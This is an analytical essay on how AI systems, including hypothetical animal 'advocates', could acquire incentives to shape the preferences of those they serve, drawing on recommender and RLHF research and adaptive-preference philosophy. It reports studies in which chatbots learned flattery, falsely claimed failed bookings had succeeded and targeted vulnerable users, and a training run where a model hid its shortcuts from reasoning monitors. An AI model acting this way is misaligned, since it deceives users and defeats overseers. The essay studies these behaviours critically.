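An AI can change preferences that its designers assumed were fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a mathematical model of a recommender that learns by trial and error and treats each user's tastes as fixed, although they drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, the recommender still learns what the population wants. But the more it repeats what has worked instead of trying alternatives, the more it can polarise the users. An advocate that mostly offered a cow whatever she chose last month could narrow her choices in the same way.

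How the feedback changes the animals depends on where it comes from. Some of it could come from the animals themselves, if the advocate learns to get replies to its calls or to bring animals closer. The advocate could still end up training them, even though this seems to let them decide. Zebra finches interact less with playback that doesn't respond to them, so an advocate that learned to get replies would learn to respond often, and the finches would call more. It could then report that the finches are very talkative. An advocate that was rewarded when animals approached would probably learn to offer food, which has turned out badly for the dolphins of Shark Bay.

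Other feedback comes from people who rate the advocate's translations. A keeper who reads "she wants to go out" and then sees the cow walk to the door will tend to approve. The advocate can earn this approval by understanding the cow better or by making her easier to understand. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same choice for a recommender that tries to predict what users will click. In the cow example, an advocate that always guesses "out" is right 88% of the time at first. If it gives the treat after "out" presses instead, *V*ₒᵤₜ rises to 2 and its guess is right 99.8% of the time. This advocate strengthens the cow's existing preference, while the one that had to pay for pasture reversed it.

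It is easier for an advocate to tell the keeper something pleasant and false than to train a cow. Carroll and colleagues think a similar problem arises with chatbots, because people who rate an answer after reading it may reward one that flatters them or hides information. A false translation would not be signal shaping, because it doesn't change the cow. But checking translations for accuracy could make signal shaping more likely. If the keeper compares each translation with what the cow does next, false ones lose points, and training her becomes a better way to win approval.

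The institution that runs the advocate also provides feedback, through its costs and the complaints it receives. If an animal shelter's neighbours complain about barking, an advocate that gives dogs a biscuit after 30 seconds of quiet will reduce the complaints, whether the dogs were barking from boredom, fear or pain. This feedback seems the most worrying, because it depends directly on what the animals ask for. A budget rewards the advocate when animals ask for little, while replies and approval can reward it when they "speak" often and clearly about anything.

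### Buyers who keep the quiet herds

The fourth route works even if the AI learns nothing after it is sold. Suppose ten companies sell advocates to dairy farms, and one of them puts its feeder indoors because the wiring is simpler there. Its cows ask for pasture less often, so farmers find the product pleasant to live with and renew their contracts. Other companies copy the design, and after some years most barns have an indoor feeder, without anyone needing to know why the herds are so content.

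Carroll and colleagues warn that economic pressures on AI companies will often conflict with the well-being of users. A person who notices that a product is bad for them can at least stop using it, but a cow can't, because the farm decides whether to keep subscribing.

Selection of this kind would probably be slow. Farms keep equipment for years, and only a few companies may compete. Farmers also care about price, repairs and milk, so a small difference in how often cows ask to go out could easily have little effect on which equipment they buy.

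### Control incentives

Several researchers have tried to work out when an AI would gain by changing what someone wants. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses causal influence diagrams, in which one node stands for the AI's decision, another for its score and the rest for other features of the situation. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

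One example from Carey and colleagues is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer has a reason to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the lecturer can't do anything about it. The lecturer therefore has what Carey and colleagues call a control incentive on attendance but not on illness.

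In general, there can be a control incentive on a variable *X* only if the arrows lead from the decision to *X* and from *X* to the score. For the cow, the path is

treat → what the cow asks for → score

Let *U* be the score under the best policy, and let *U*(*X*_d) be the score if *X* took the value it would have under some other decision *d* while everything else stayed the same. There is a control incentive on *X* if, for every best policy, the expected values of *U* and *U*(*X*_d) differ in some situation that can arise, for some *d*. If treats are free, the advocate's best policy is to give them after "in" presses, and it eventually scores 0.94. If it still gave treats but the cow's button presses (*X*) were what they would have been without them, it would score 0.56. The whole gain of 0.38 comes from the change in what she asks for.

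Carey and colleagues apply the test to a social media system that gets its reward from clicks. The posts it shows affect users' opinions, and their opinions affect what they click, so the system may have an incentive to change opinions. For instance, emotional users may be easier to predict. The incentive disappears if either effect is missing.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If an hour outside took nothing off the advocate's score, the cow's requests would still be part of that score, but the advocate would get 1 for meeting any of them and gain nothing from changing them. The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Agent Incentives*, where they rename the idea an "instrumental control incentive". Their definition also leaves out side effects. If an AI scored only on clean floors had controlled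 the grain feeder in the dairy barn, it would have had a control incentive on where the cows stood but none on their wish for pasture, even though the number of cows that wanted to go out would still have fallen.

### Why short-sighted training does not always help

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. This isn't always bad, since a system that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer. But an algorithm meant to predict users better can also improve its score by changing which users it has or what they like.

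Treats could change what individual cows ask for. The farmer could also change the herd's requests by selling the cows that keep pressing "out". The remaining herd would then ask for pasture less, even if no cow had learned anything. Either change would raise the advocate's average score.

An obvious remedy is to make the advocate maximize only its score on the current request. Suppose each treat lowers that score by 0.1. A treat affects only later requests, so a short-sighted advocate should never give one, while an advocate that looks far enough ahead should give treats because its average score would eventually reach 0.85.

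Krueger and colleagues tested this remedy with a simple game in which a program chooses at each step to "cooperate" or "defect". Like giving a treat, cooperating loses the program half a point now but gains it a whole point at the next step. A program that maximizes only its score at the current step should always defect, and with ordinary training the programs nearly always learned to do so.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many programs side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies some settings. The programs often began to cooperate, more so with large populations and short intervals. Each program still learned only from its immediate reward. But those that happened to cooperate had collected more points by the time the outer loop compared them, so the loop copied them.

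Buyers could act as the outer loop for advocates. Even if each company trained its product to optimize only for the current request, farmers would still compare products by their results after a year. The analogy is loose because farms change equipment slowly, but it shows that a designer can't guarantee short-sightedness by controlling only the training inside the product.

Some programs learned to cooperate without any outer loop. With Q-learning, a common method, set to ignore all future reward, three of five runs ended up cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by averaging the rewards that have followed it. These programs tended to repeat themselves, so most of their cooperative steps came just after another cooperative step, when they also received the point that the earlier step had earned. They therefore overestimated the value of cooperating.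 An advocate could make the same mistake if it gave treats for weeks at a time. In those weeks the cow would already have learned to press "in" from earlier treats, and the advocate would credit their effect to the latest one.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender, in which reading about a topic makes users more interested in it and users who dislike what they see tend to leave. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The outer loop increased these changes only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced them in less accurate ones. If advocates behave similarly, tests on a weak early version could give false reassurance.

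Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by constantly moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The experiments show that a program can learn to change its surroundings for later benefit even when it was designed to ignore the future. But the environments are tiny, and the researchers built the possibility of change into them, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice.

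Looking further ahead can sometimes help. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it because it gets a click today, while one that looks further may avoid it because it makes users trust the site less. Wrens soon stop responding to a loudspeaker that plays a rival's song. An advocate rewarded for today's responses would keep playing the song until the wrens ignored it, while one that planned for the whole season might play it less often. But planning that far ahead would also make it worthwhile to spend weeks teaching a cow to press "in".

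### Which of the cow's preferences count?

So far, the cow has liked pasture as much as ever, and only her requests have changed. If what she likes also changes, it is less clear what would count as serving her well.

Carroll and colleagues study this with a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function that scores how good each step is. In their version, the reward function *R*_θ depends on the person's state of mind, θ, and the AI's actions can change θ. The same event can therefore be good according to one state of mind and bad according to another.

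One way to measure an AI's influence on a person is to compare it with an AI that does nothing. The AI has influenced the person if their preferences would develop differently without it. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for that objective influences the person. This includes influence that is only a side effect, so the concept is broader than that of a control incentive.

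A second invented cow shows why the choice of objective matters. At first, she values an hour outside at 1 and an hour indoors at 0.5. If she spends 100 hours in a comfortable barn, her tastes change permanently, and she values an hour outside at 0.4 and an hour indoors at 1.2. If the advocate does nothing, she stays on pasture. This advocate has no costs to consider, and its only objective is to satisfy her preferences.

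| Whose preferences count | What the advocate should do |
| --- | --- |
| The cow as she is at the start | Leave her on pasture |
| The cow as she is at each moment | Change her, if she will live with the result for long enough |
| The cow as she will be at the end | Change her at once |
| The cow as she would be without the advocate | Leave her on pasture |
| Every cow she could become | Leave her on pasture |

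In the second row, she loses 0.5 an hour during the 100 hours of the change, or 50 in total. Afterwards she gains 0.2 an hour compared with her old life, so she makes up the loss after another 250 hours. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two states of mind and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment will have an incentive to make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

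The last row comes from the paper's own rule, which allows an AI to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. The original cow objects to the barn, so the advocate must leave her alone. The rule is safe but very cautious, and in several of the paper's examples it forbids the AI from doing anything. The paper compares eight objectives in all and concludes that each either permits bad influence in some cases or prevents too much.

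Counting only the original preferences is not always safe. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who wants above all to be a poet. An AI that serves his original preferences will push him into poetry, even though he will hate the life once he has it. A cow that longs for rich spring grass could be in a similar position if the grass made her ill.

Their closest parallel to the refused cow is a cooking game in which a person can deliver either onions or finished soups, and comes to enjoy whichever task they do more. A meal needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who likes delivering onions has more chances to enjoy the game. A robot maximising this enjoyment can block the plates until the person gives up, starts carrying onions and grows to like it, ending up truly satisfied. The cow whose "out" requests failed had only learned that a button didn't work, but if she also grew fond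 of the barn while shut in, she would be in the same position as this player.

Counting preferences moment by moment is harder still with animals. Carroll and colleagues point out that it requires comparing the strength of a person's feelings before and after the change, which philosophers dispute. Button presses can't provide that comparison. In the formula for the first cow, her presses depend only on the difference between *V*ᵢₙ and *V*ₒᵤₜ. If the changed cow valued the barn at 0.8 and pasture at 0, instead of 1.2 and 0.4, she would press the buttons exactly as often. But she would then be worse off than on pasture before the change, and the advocate should have left her alone. Her choices could never show which cow the farm has, although measures of health or stress might help.

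It is also hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a farm animal. A cow without an advocate develops as the farmer's routine leads her to, not naturally, and the horses' answers seemed to depend on whether their owners had already put a blanket on them. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people build their preferences partly through interaction, including through being asked about them. They want AI developers to govern how preferences change over time instead of treating them as fixed targets. Their evidence comes from humans, such as studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. How much of this applies to cattle is uncertain, but an advocate that asks a cow the same question every hour can hardly assume that asking has no effect.

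### When is there no incentive?

An advocate has no incentive to change animals' preferences if it can't affect them. One that only analyses old recordings can't affect them unless people act on its reports. Carroll and colleagues call a situation uninfluenceable if the person's preferences develop the same way whatever the AI does.

The advocate also lacks this incentive if its score doesn't depend on what the animals come to want. Designers can try to arrange this by changing the objective, but Carey and colleagues warn about proxies. Suppose a farm stops scoring the advocate on button presses and scores it on hours of quiet instead. If cows that want to go out are noisier, the advocate still benefits when cows don't want to go out.

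Sometimes the animals' wants do affect the score, but changing them costs more than it brings in, as when a treat costs the first advocate more than 0.43. That protection would disappear if feed became cheaper or farm labour more expensive.

The same conditions have to hold for the operator who adjusts the advocate and the buyers who choose it, because their choices can favor advocates that train animals even if the AI itself has no reason to do so. A farm that pays for both the pasture and the advocate will rarely meet these conditions. Putting someone else in charge of the advocate might only reverse the incentive. An animal charity that raised money with the advocate's reports would benefit from animals that complained more, and rewards can train animals to complain, just as biscuits can teach a dog to bark.

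## Have AI systems changed the preferences people express to them?

The cow with two buttons was hypothetical, but researchers have run experiments in which a learning system could score higher by influencing whoever gave it answers. The answers came from people or from language models standing in for them. Experiments with simulated users can show what a system will learn to do, but researchers need real users to test whether it works on people.

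These experiments also differ in what they changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes in what people do from changes in what they like, and notes that each can cause the other. Online platforms mostly infer what users like from what they click or buy, so they can't easily tell the two apart.

### Steering choices with equal rewards

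In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an AI to steer people's choices. In the first of three experiments, each person repeatedly chose between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. After each choice, they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The AI decided before each choice which of the squares would pay, and it scored a point whenever the person chose its target square. It had to assign exactly 25 smiley faces to each square over the game, so it couldn't make the target pay more.

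Training such an AI on live people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from 484 people who had played without the AI. A second network practised steering the first, then played against 157 people recruited online. They chose the target 70% of the time. Since both options carried equal rewards, one would naively expect 50%.

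Simulated games show how it managed this. The AI rewarded the player for choosing the target early on, until the player had settled on it, and then only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player there. It used up the other square's smiley faces when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back. For them, the AI put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

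The two squares offered the same number of rewards, but the players received more from one than from the other. A farm could do something similar by offering pasture and indoor feed for the same number of hours but opening the pasture mostly when cows lie down.

The players presumably wanted the cents as much at the end as at the start, but their impression of which square paid had changed, as happened with the cow whose "out" requests failed. They also had no reason to care about left or right. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which making a choice changed people's preferences mainly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. If steering works in a similar way, the 70% is a poor guide to choices between things that matter to the chooser.

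In the second experiment, 139 people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The AI could change only the order of the shapes and had no access to people's responses. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people tend to make mistakes. With the AI's order, people made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

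The third was an investment game of ten rounds. Each round, the person received 20 units and could send some to the AI. The AI received triple that amount and chose how much to return. One version of the AI, which played 209 people, tried to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot early on to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, which played 155 people, aimed for equal earnings and narrowed the gap between the two sides. Dezfouli and colleagues stress that the same method can be used for cooperation. Whether the method benefits the person depends on the goal someone gives the AI, and in the first game that goal had nothing to do with what the person wanted.

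### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get good ratings from simulated users. Nobody told the chatbots to steer the users. Companies can collect such ratings from real users for free.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training. It talked with users played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers then trained it towards conversations with very good ratings and away from those with very bad ones, and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The same thing happened with models from the Gemma-2 family, including one more than three times as large.

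Much of what the chatbots learned was flattery, which does not require the user to change. Some users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Others asked political questions that revealed their own views, and the chatbot learned to agree with those views, however extreme.

A third group of simulated users were undecided about something risky, such as trying a cigarette. The researchers designed these users to have a good experience if they went ahead, and then to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but in it the chatbot got higher ratings by changing what users did.

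The booking conversations come closest to an advocate that trains its principal to want what is convenient. Users asked the chatbot to book things such as flights, but its booking tool always failed. They gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, and they couldn't see the tool, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often tried to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users who decided not to travel would have no reason to give it a bad rating for a failed booking.

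This gives limited support to the worry that checking an advocate's translations for accuracy could make training the animals more attractive. The conversations lasted only two turns, a language model played the traveller, and the researchers counted attempts to dissuade rather than lasting changes in what anyone wanted.

The chatbots could also single out users who were open to manipulation. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no differently from the original chatbot. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to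 stop the harmful encouragement. An advocate with a record for each cow could likewise learn to give treats only to the cows that respond to them, and the herd average might hardly change.

The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would behave that way. It does show that a common kind of training finds such users if they exist. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly releasing these chatbots to real users would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions.

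In April 2025 OpenAI also withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. This is evidence about the chatbot's behavior, but it doesn't show whether users came to want anything different. Social media offers a better test of lasting change. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmically ranked feed to one in date order. Over three months this changed what people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Three months is short compared with years of use, and political views are probably harder to change than musical taste. Still, a system with an incentive to change people and daily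 access to them may not change them much.

### Teaching people to answer in a usable form

Researchers sometimes set out to change people's answers for a good reason. Many AI systems learn what people want by asking which of two behaviours they prefer. The algorithm has to assume a rule that leads from what people want to what they answer, and if they follow a different rule, it draws the wrong conclusions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make real people follow the rule that the algorithm assumed. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

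Participants learned a simple driving game in which each move costs a point, a coin is worth one point and reaching the goal is worth 50. They then saw pairs of short paths and said which they preferred. Suppose the vehicle is four moves from the goal. Path A makes two moves away from it and collects a coin. Path B makes two moves towards it. Both rules in the main experiments give the probability of preferring A as

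*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*_B − *s*_A))

but they define the score *s* differently. One rule counts only the points along the path, which are −1 for A and −2 for B, so *P*(A) is 73%. The other rule counts how many points a path throws away compared with the best possible play. B wastes nothing. A leaves the vehicle six moves from the goal and so wastes three points in all, and *P*(A) falls to 5%. Someone who thinks in the second way and chooses B could lead an algorithm that assumes the first to conclude that the person dislikes coins.

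The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other, each with a comparison group.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Towards points along the path | Towards good decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showed each path's score under the rule | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught the rule in the same game | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
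| Changed only the question | 9 | Small shift | No reliable shift |

In the last row, the comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The groups were small, so the failure to find some shifts is weak evidence that there were none. People's answers already fitted the good-decisions rule fairly well without any help, which left less room for improvement.

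In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this question would make people consider where a path ended as well as its points. It moved their answers in that direction, but not reliably. It also had an unintended effect, reliably moving their answers towards the good-decisions rule.

This is signal shaping done openly, to make feedback easier to learn from, since the training told people which rule to use and how. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they did not seek to change what people valued. They had taught everyone the value of each coin and move beforehand, so they could check whether an algorithm recovered those values from the answers. Usually it did so more often after the intervention. But when they taught people to count points along the path, the answers fitted the assumed rule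 better while the algorithm did comparatively badly at learning what the points were worth, which the researchers attribute to a known weakness of that rule. Answers can therefore fit a rule better and still be a worse guide to what someone wants.

The horses' trainers also wanted answers they could interpret. But no one can tell a horse how much to value warmth and freedom and then check its answers against that. If its answers change after a lesson, it may be expressing the same want more clearly, or it may now want something else.

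### A penalty that changed only the report

An accident at Google is a clear example of pressure on a report, although here the AI was the one being trained. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not feed into any released model.

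Over the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

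Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The figures show that training against a report can change the report while the behavior stays the same or gets worse. They come from a language model, so they don't measure how quickly an animal would learn.

### What carries over to animals?

People have defences that animals lack. A traveller whose chatbot lied about a flight finds out at the airport and can complain, warn others or use another company. Williams and colleagues expected users to discover such lies eventually, but thought the subtler attempts to discourage booking would be harder to detect. Animals would struggle to report either kind. A cow may learn that a button has stopped working, but she can't tell the farmer that it used to work, or learn from a cow on another farm that buttons there still do.

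Keepers also control much stronger rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues shifted people's choices with one-cent payments, in a game the players could quit. A farm controls a cow's feed, space and company all day. It also faces no rule like the one that made the AI assign 25 rewards to each square. That rule made the task difficult, because without it the AI could have rewarded only the target square and would hardly have needed a model of the player.

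Subtle steering requires a good model of the learner, which gives animals some protection. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version of their AI to steer a simple Q-learning program, and it got that program to choose the target 73% of the time. Against the network that imitated people, it managed only 58%, while the version trained for people managed 76%. The version trained for people managed only 55% against the Q-learning program. An advocate that relied on a textbook account of learning, or on data from another breed, might likewise lose most of its ability to steer an animal by timing alone, though it could still steer the animal with a bucket of grain.

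An advocate for farm animals might have enough interactions to learn from. The squares game in the simulations lasted 100 rounds, and a cow that visits a milking robot five to seven times a day makes 100 visits within three weeks. Williams and colleagues used about 128,000 different openings for their conversations. A herd of 80 cows, each making six visits a day, would take about nine months to reach that number, but a company with robots on 1,000 such farms would record as many visits in under seven hours. A visit carries much less information than a conversation, however. An advocate for wild animals would have far fewer interactions, and one for whales might wait weeks for a single reply.

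Persuasion carries over least to animals, because no one can give a cow a reason in words, as the booking chatbot did when it gave the traveller a reason to doubt the trip. An AI advocate could still make pasture less appealing with a slow gate, or play calls that keep the cow near the herd. These methods are clumsier, and someone in the barn could notice them more easily than anyone could notice a leading question in a private chat.

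Researchers can also ask people afterwards what they were trying to do, though the answers aren't always reliable. The players in the squares game, for example, could have said that they only wanted the money. With animals, researchers have only behaviour. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that an observer can't infer both what an agent wants and how rationally it pursues it from behaviour alone, without further assumptions. If a cow presses "in" 70% of the time, she may like the barn, or she may want pasture and have learned badly from a misleading schedule.

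## When is a trained preference still the animal's own?

Suppose better tests showed that the cow that presses "in" does like the barn, though she may not have liked it a year ago, before the grain and the slow gate. An advocate that reports this is telling the farmer the truth, and closing the pasture would take away nothing the cow wants. Many people would still feel that the farm had cheated her. Philosophers have argued about that feeling since the early 1980s, mostly when discussing people who have very little and do not complain.

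### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to attack a simple form of utilitarianism, in which the best policy is the one that satisfies the most wants. On this view, a fox that no longer wants grapes loses nothing by going without, and a government could improve its citizens' lives by getting them to want less. Elster asked why justice should be measured by how well people's wants are satisfied when a lack of options may have produced those wants.

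Elster called the fox's change of mind adaptive preference formation. Wanting something out of reach causes tension, which goes away if the person stops wanting it. The person neither plans this change nor notices it. A villager who tries city life and comes to prefer it has instead learned something, and will probably still prefer the city if forced to go home, but an adapted preference tends to reverse when the options change. Elster also distinguished manipulation, in which somebody else causes the change for their own ends.

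The cow's preference is hard to classify. If the farmer meant the grain to make her fond of the barn, he manipulated her. If he chose the feeder's spot only to keep the door clear, he didn't manipulate her, but she also wasn't consoling herself for losing the pasture, as the fox consoled himself for the grapes he couldn't reach.

Some animals may, like the fox with the grapes, come to want something less after they don't get it. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, had capuchin monkeys choose between two colours of sweet that they seemed to like equally. When the monkeys were then offered the rejected colour and a third that they had seemed to like just as much, they tended to take the third. Critics replied that the first choice may have revealed a slight preference the monkeys already had. Hens may be less prone to this shift in preference. Nicol (2023),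 in *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, says that in the little research so far, hens seem to judge a situation as it is, not by whether it is getting better or worse. If this means they don't feel disappointment, they have no tension to relieve by changing what they want.

The economist Amartya Sen supported this worry with survey data in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. (The widows may have felt ill and not thought it worth mentioning, in which case only their signal had changed.) The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh were malnourished and had no reliable clean water,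 but showed no anger about it until the subject came up in a government programme. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should ask what people are able to do and be, which they call capabilities, and rely less on how satisfied people say they are.

Others think adaptation doesn't deserve its bad reputation. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. A pianist who injures a hand and comes to prefer teaching to performing has adapted, but it would be odd to tell her she is wrong. Bruckner's test is whether the holder would endorse the preference on reflection. Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argues that when a preference deserves less weight than usual, the fact that it is adaptive doesn't explain why, so we should look for whatever else is wrong with it.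 Elizabeth Barnes warns in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that too much suspicion of adaptive preferences lets others dismiss disabled people who say they are content with their lives.

Together, these writers suggest checking four things about a preference: how it arose, whether its holder endorses it on reflection, whether it would last if the holder had more options, and whether the thing preferred is good for the holder.

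### Every kept animal has a trainer

Reflection is of little use here, because endorsing a preference requires an attitude towards it, and few if any animals seem to have such attitudes. Monkeys will skip a memory question they are likely to get wrong, which suggests that they sense their own uncertainty, but that is much simpler than asking whether one ought to have a preference. Dos Santos (2025), in *O que é bom para os animais?*, makes the same objection to theories that count only informed preferences, since animals can't meet that condition. We could ask what a cow would endorse if she could reflect, but the advocate would have to make up the answer.

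History looks more promising, because we can often find out how an animal came to want something. Regent honeyeaters in Australian zoos are a well-documented case. In *Zoo-bred female birds prefer songs of zoo-bred males*, Appleby, Tripovich and colleagues played recordings to zoo-bred females, who could enter the aviary with the loudspeaker or stay out. The females were no more likely to enter when they heard the odd song of zoo males than when they heard wild honeyeater song or another species' song. But those that entered responded faster, came closer to the speaker and stayed longer when it played zoo song.

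The zoos caused this preference, because zoo song was the only honeyeater song most of the females had known. If a preference caused by an animal's keepers isn't the animal's own, then this preference isn't the females' own.

But a wild female's taste is also partly learned. According to *Auditory and sexual preferences for a father's song can co-emerge*, a study of Bengalese finches, female zebra finches seem to favour their own species' song without having learned to, but whether they recognise their own subspecies by its song depends on the song of the male that raised them. If we disregarded everything a female had learned, we might be left with little more than a preference for her own species.

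Wild honeyeater females may have changed their taste to suit what was available. Between 2015 and 2019, 5% to 10% of males in the Blue Mountains sang the clipped song, and they were less successful at finding mates. Scimex's *Aussie honeyeaters in the Blue Mountains are singing a whole new song* reports that since 2020 the share has been between 50% and 75% each year, and that these males have become more successful. *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) suggests that females come to prefer a song as it becomes common. The same review also suggests that where birds are very sparse, a female may meet only one male, in which case her choice of mate doesn't show which song she likes. But if the females' taste did shift, they adapted to their options just as the fox did, with no keeper involved. It is hard to see what was wrong with that, so Dorsey's argument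 looks right for these birds.

Under a narrower version of the historical test, a preference would fail if someone who stood to gain from it had steered it. The honeyeaters' preference passes, because the zoos gained nothing from females that ignored wild song. The barn cow's preference probably fails, even if nobody meant to change her, because the farm kept a feeder that saved it money. Although this version picks out more of the troubling cases, it is a test of the people. It gives the farmer a reason to distrust the cow's preference for the barn, but no guidance on what to do for a cow that now has no other preference.

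### Hens that had never seen grass

Marian Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, began testing hens' housing preferences in the 1970s, when egg producers argued that hens in battery cages were well fed and had adapted. In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), Dawkins first let hens move freely between a battery cage and a much larger pen. They showed no preference, which surprised her. She thought the hens might not have seen much difference, since both were bare and indoors and the pen mainly offered more room and some wood shavings.

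The hens then chose between a cage and an outdoor run. Birds that had been living outside showed a strong, consistent preference for the run. Birds from battery cages came to prefer it too, but only after they had got used to it. An advocate that offered each caged hen the choice only once, on the first day, could have recorded her choice correctly and still reported that caged hens like cages.

Previous housing did not affect every choice. In Dawkins (1978), *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, hens preferred a large cage to a small one and a grass floor to a wire floor. When they had to choose between space and grass, they took a small cage with grass over a larger one with wire. Faunalytics' *Letting Chickens Be Chickens* notes that hens from battery cages and hens from outside did not differ significantly here. With only 16 birds, the experiment could easily have missed a modest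 difference.

In Dawkins, hens with different histories came to agree. This is better evidence that the caged hens' later choice was their own than the fact that they knew both the cage and the run. If birds from cages and birds from runs both choose the run once they know it, where they used to live explains little of the choice. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both, but an animal can know both options and still have had its tastes changed. The hypothetical cow that spent 100 hours in a comfortable barn, for example, still remembered pasture.

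Nobody has shown anything like this for the honeyeaters. The females in the playback experiment could approach a speaker playing wild song, so in that narrow sense they kept their preference when given a wider choice. But they heard the song only briefly, and brief exposure can mislead, as a caged hen's first few minutes with grass did. A female that lived among wild males for a year might change her preference.

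An animal may also stay where it is, even with the door open, because its past has left it unable to leave. Nicol describes experiments in which chicks raised with ramps and barriers were later better at finding their way to food and companions, so a hen raised on a flat floor might avoid a raised perch because she has never learned to get there. Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), cites a harsher example. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and colleagues gave dogs electric shocks that they couldn't escape. Later, when the dogs could have escaped by jumping a low barrier, most of them lay down and took the shocks. The experimenters had to drag them across repeatedly before they began to jump by themselves, so staying didn't show that they preferred it.

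Hens can also keep wanting to do something they have no chance to do. Nicol kept hens in confined spaces for one or two months and then gave them room, and the hens stretched and flapped far more than usual, as though the urge had been building up. Behaviours such as huddling and panting don't rebound like this. A rebound is therefore a sign of a particular kind of motivation, and its absence doesn't prove that a want has gone. But in this case the egg producers were wrong, because the hens had stopped flapping for lack of room.

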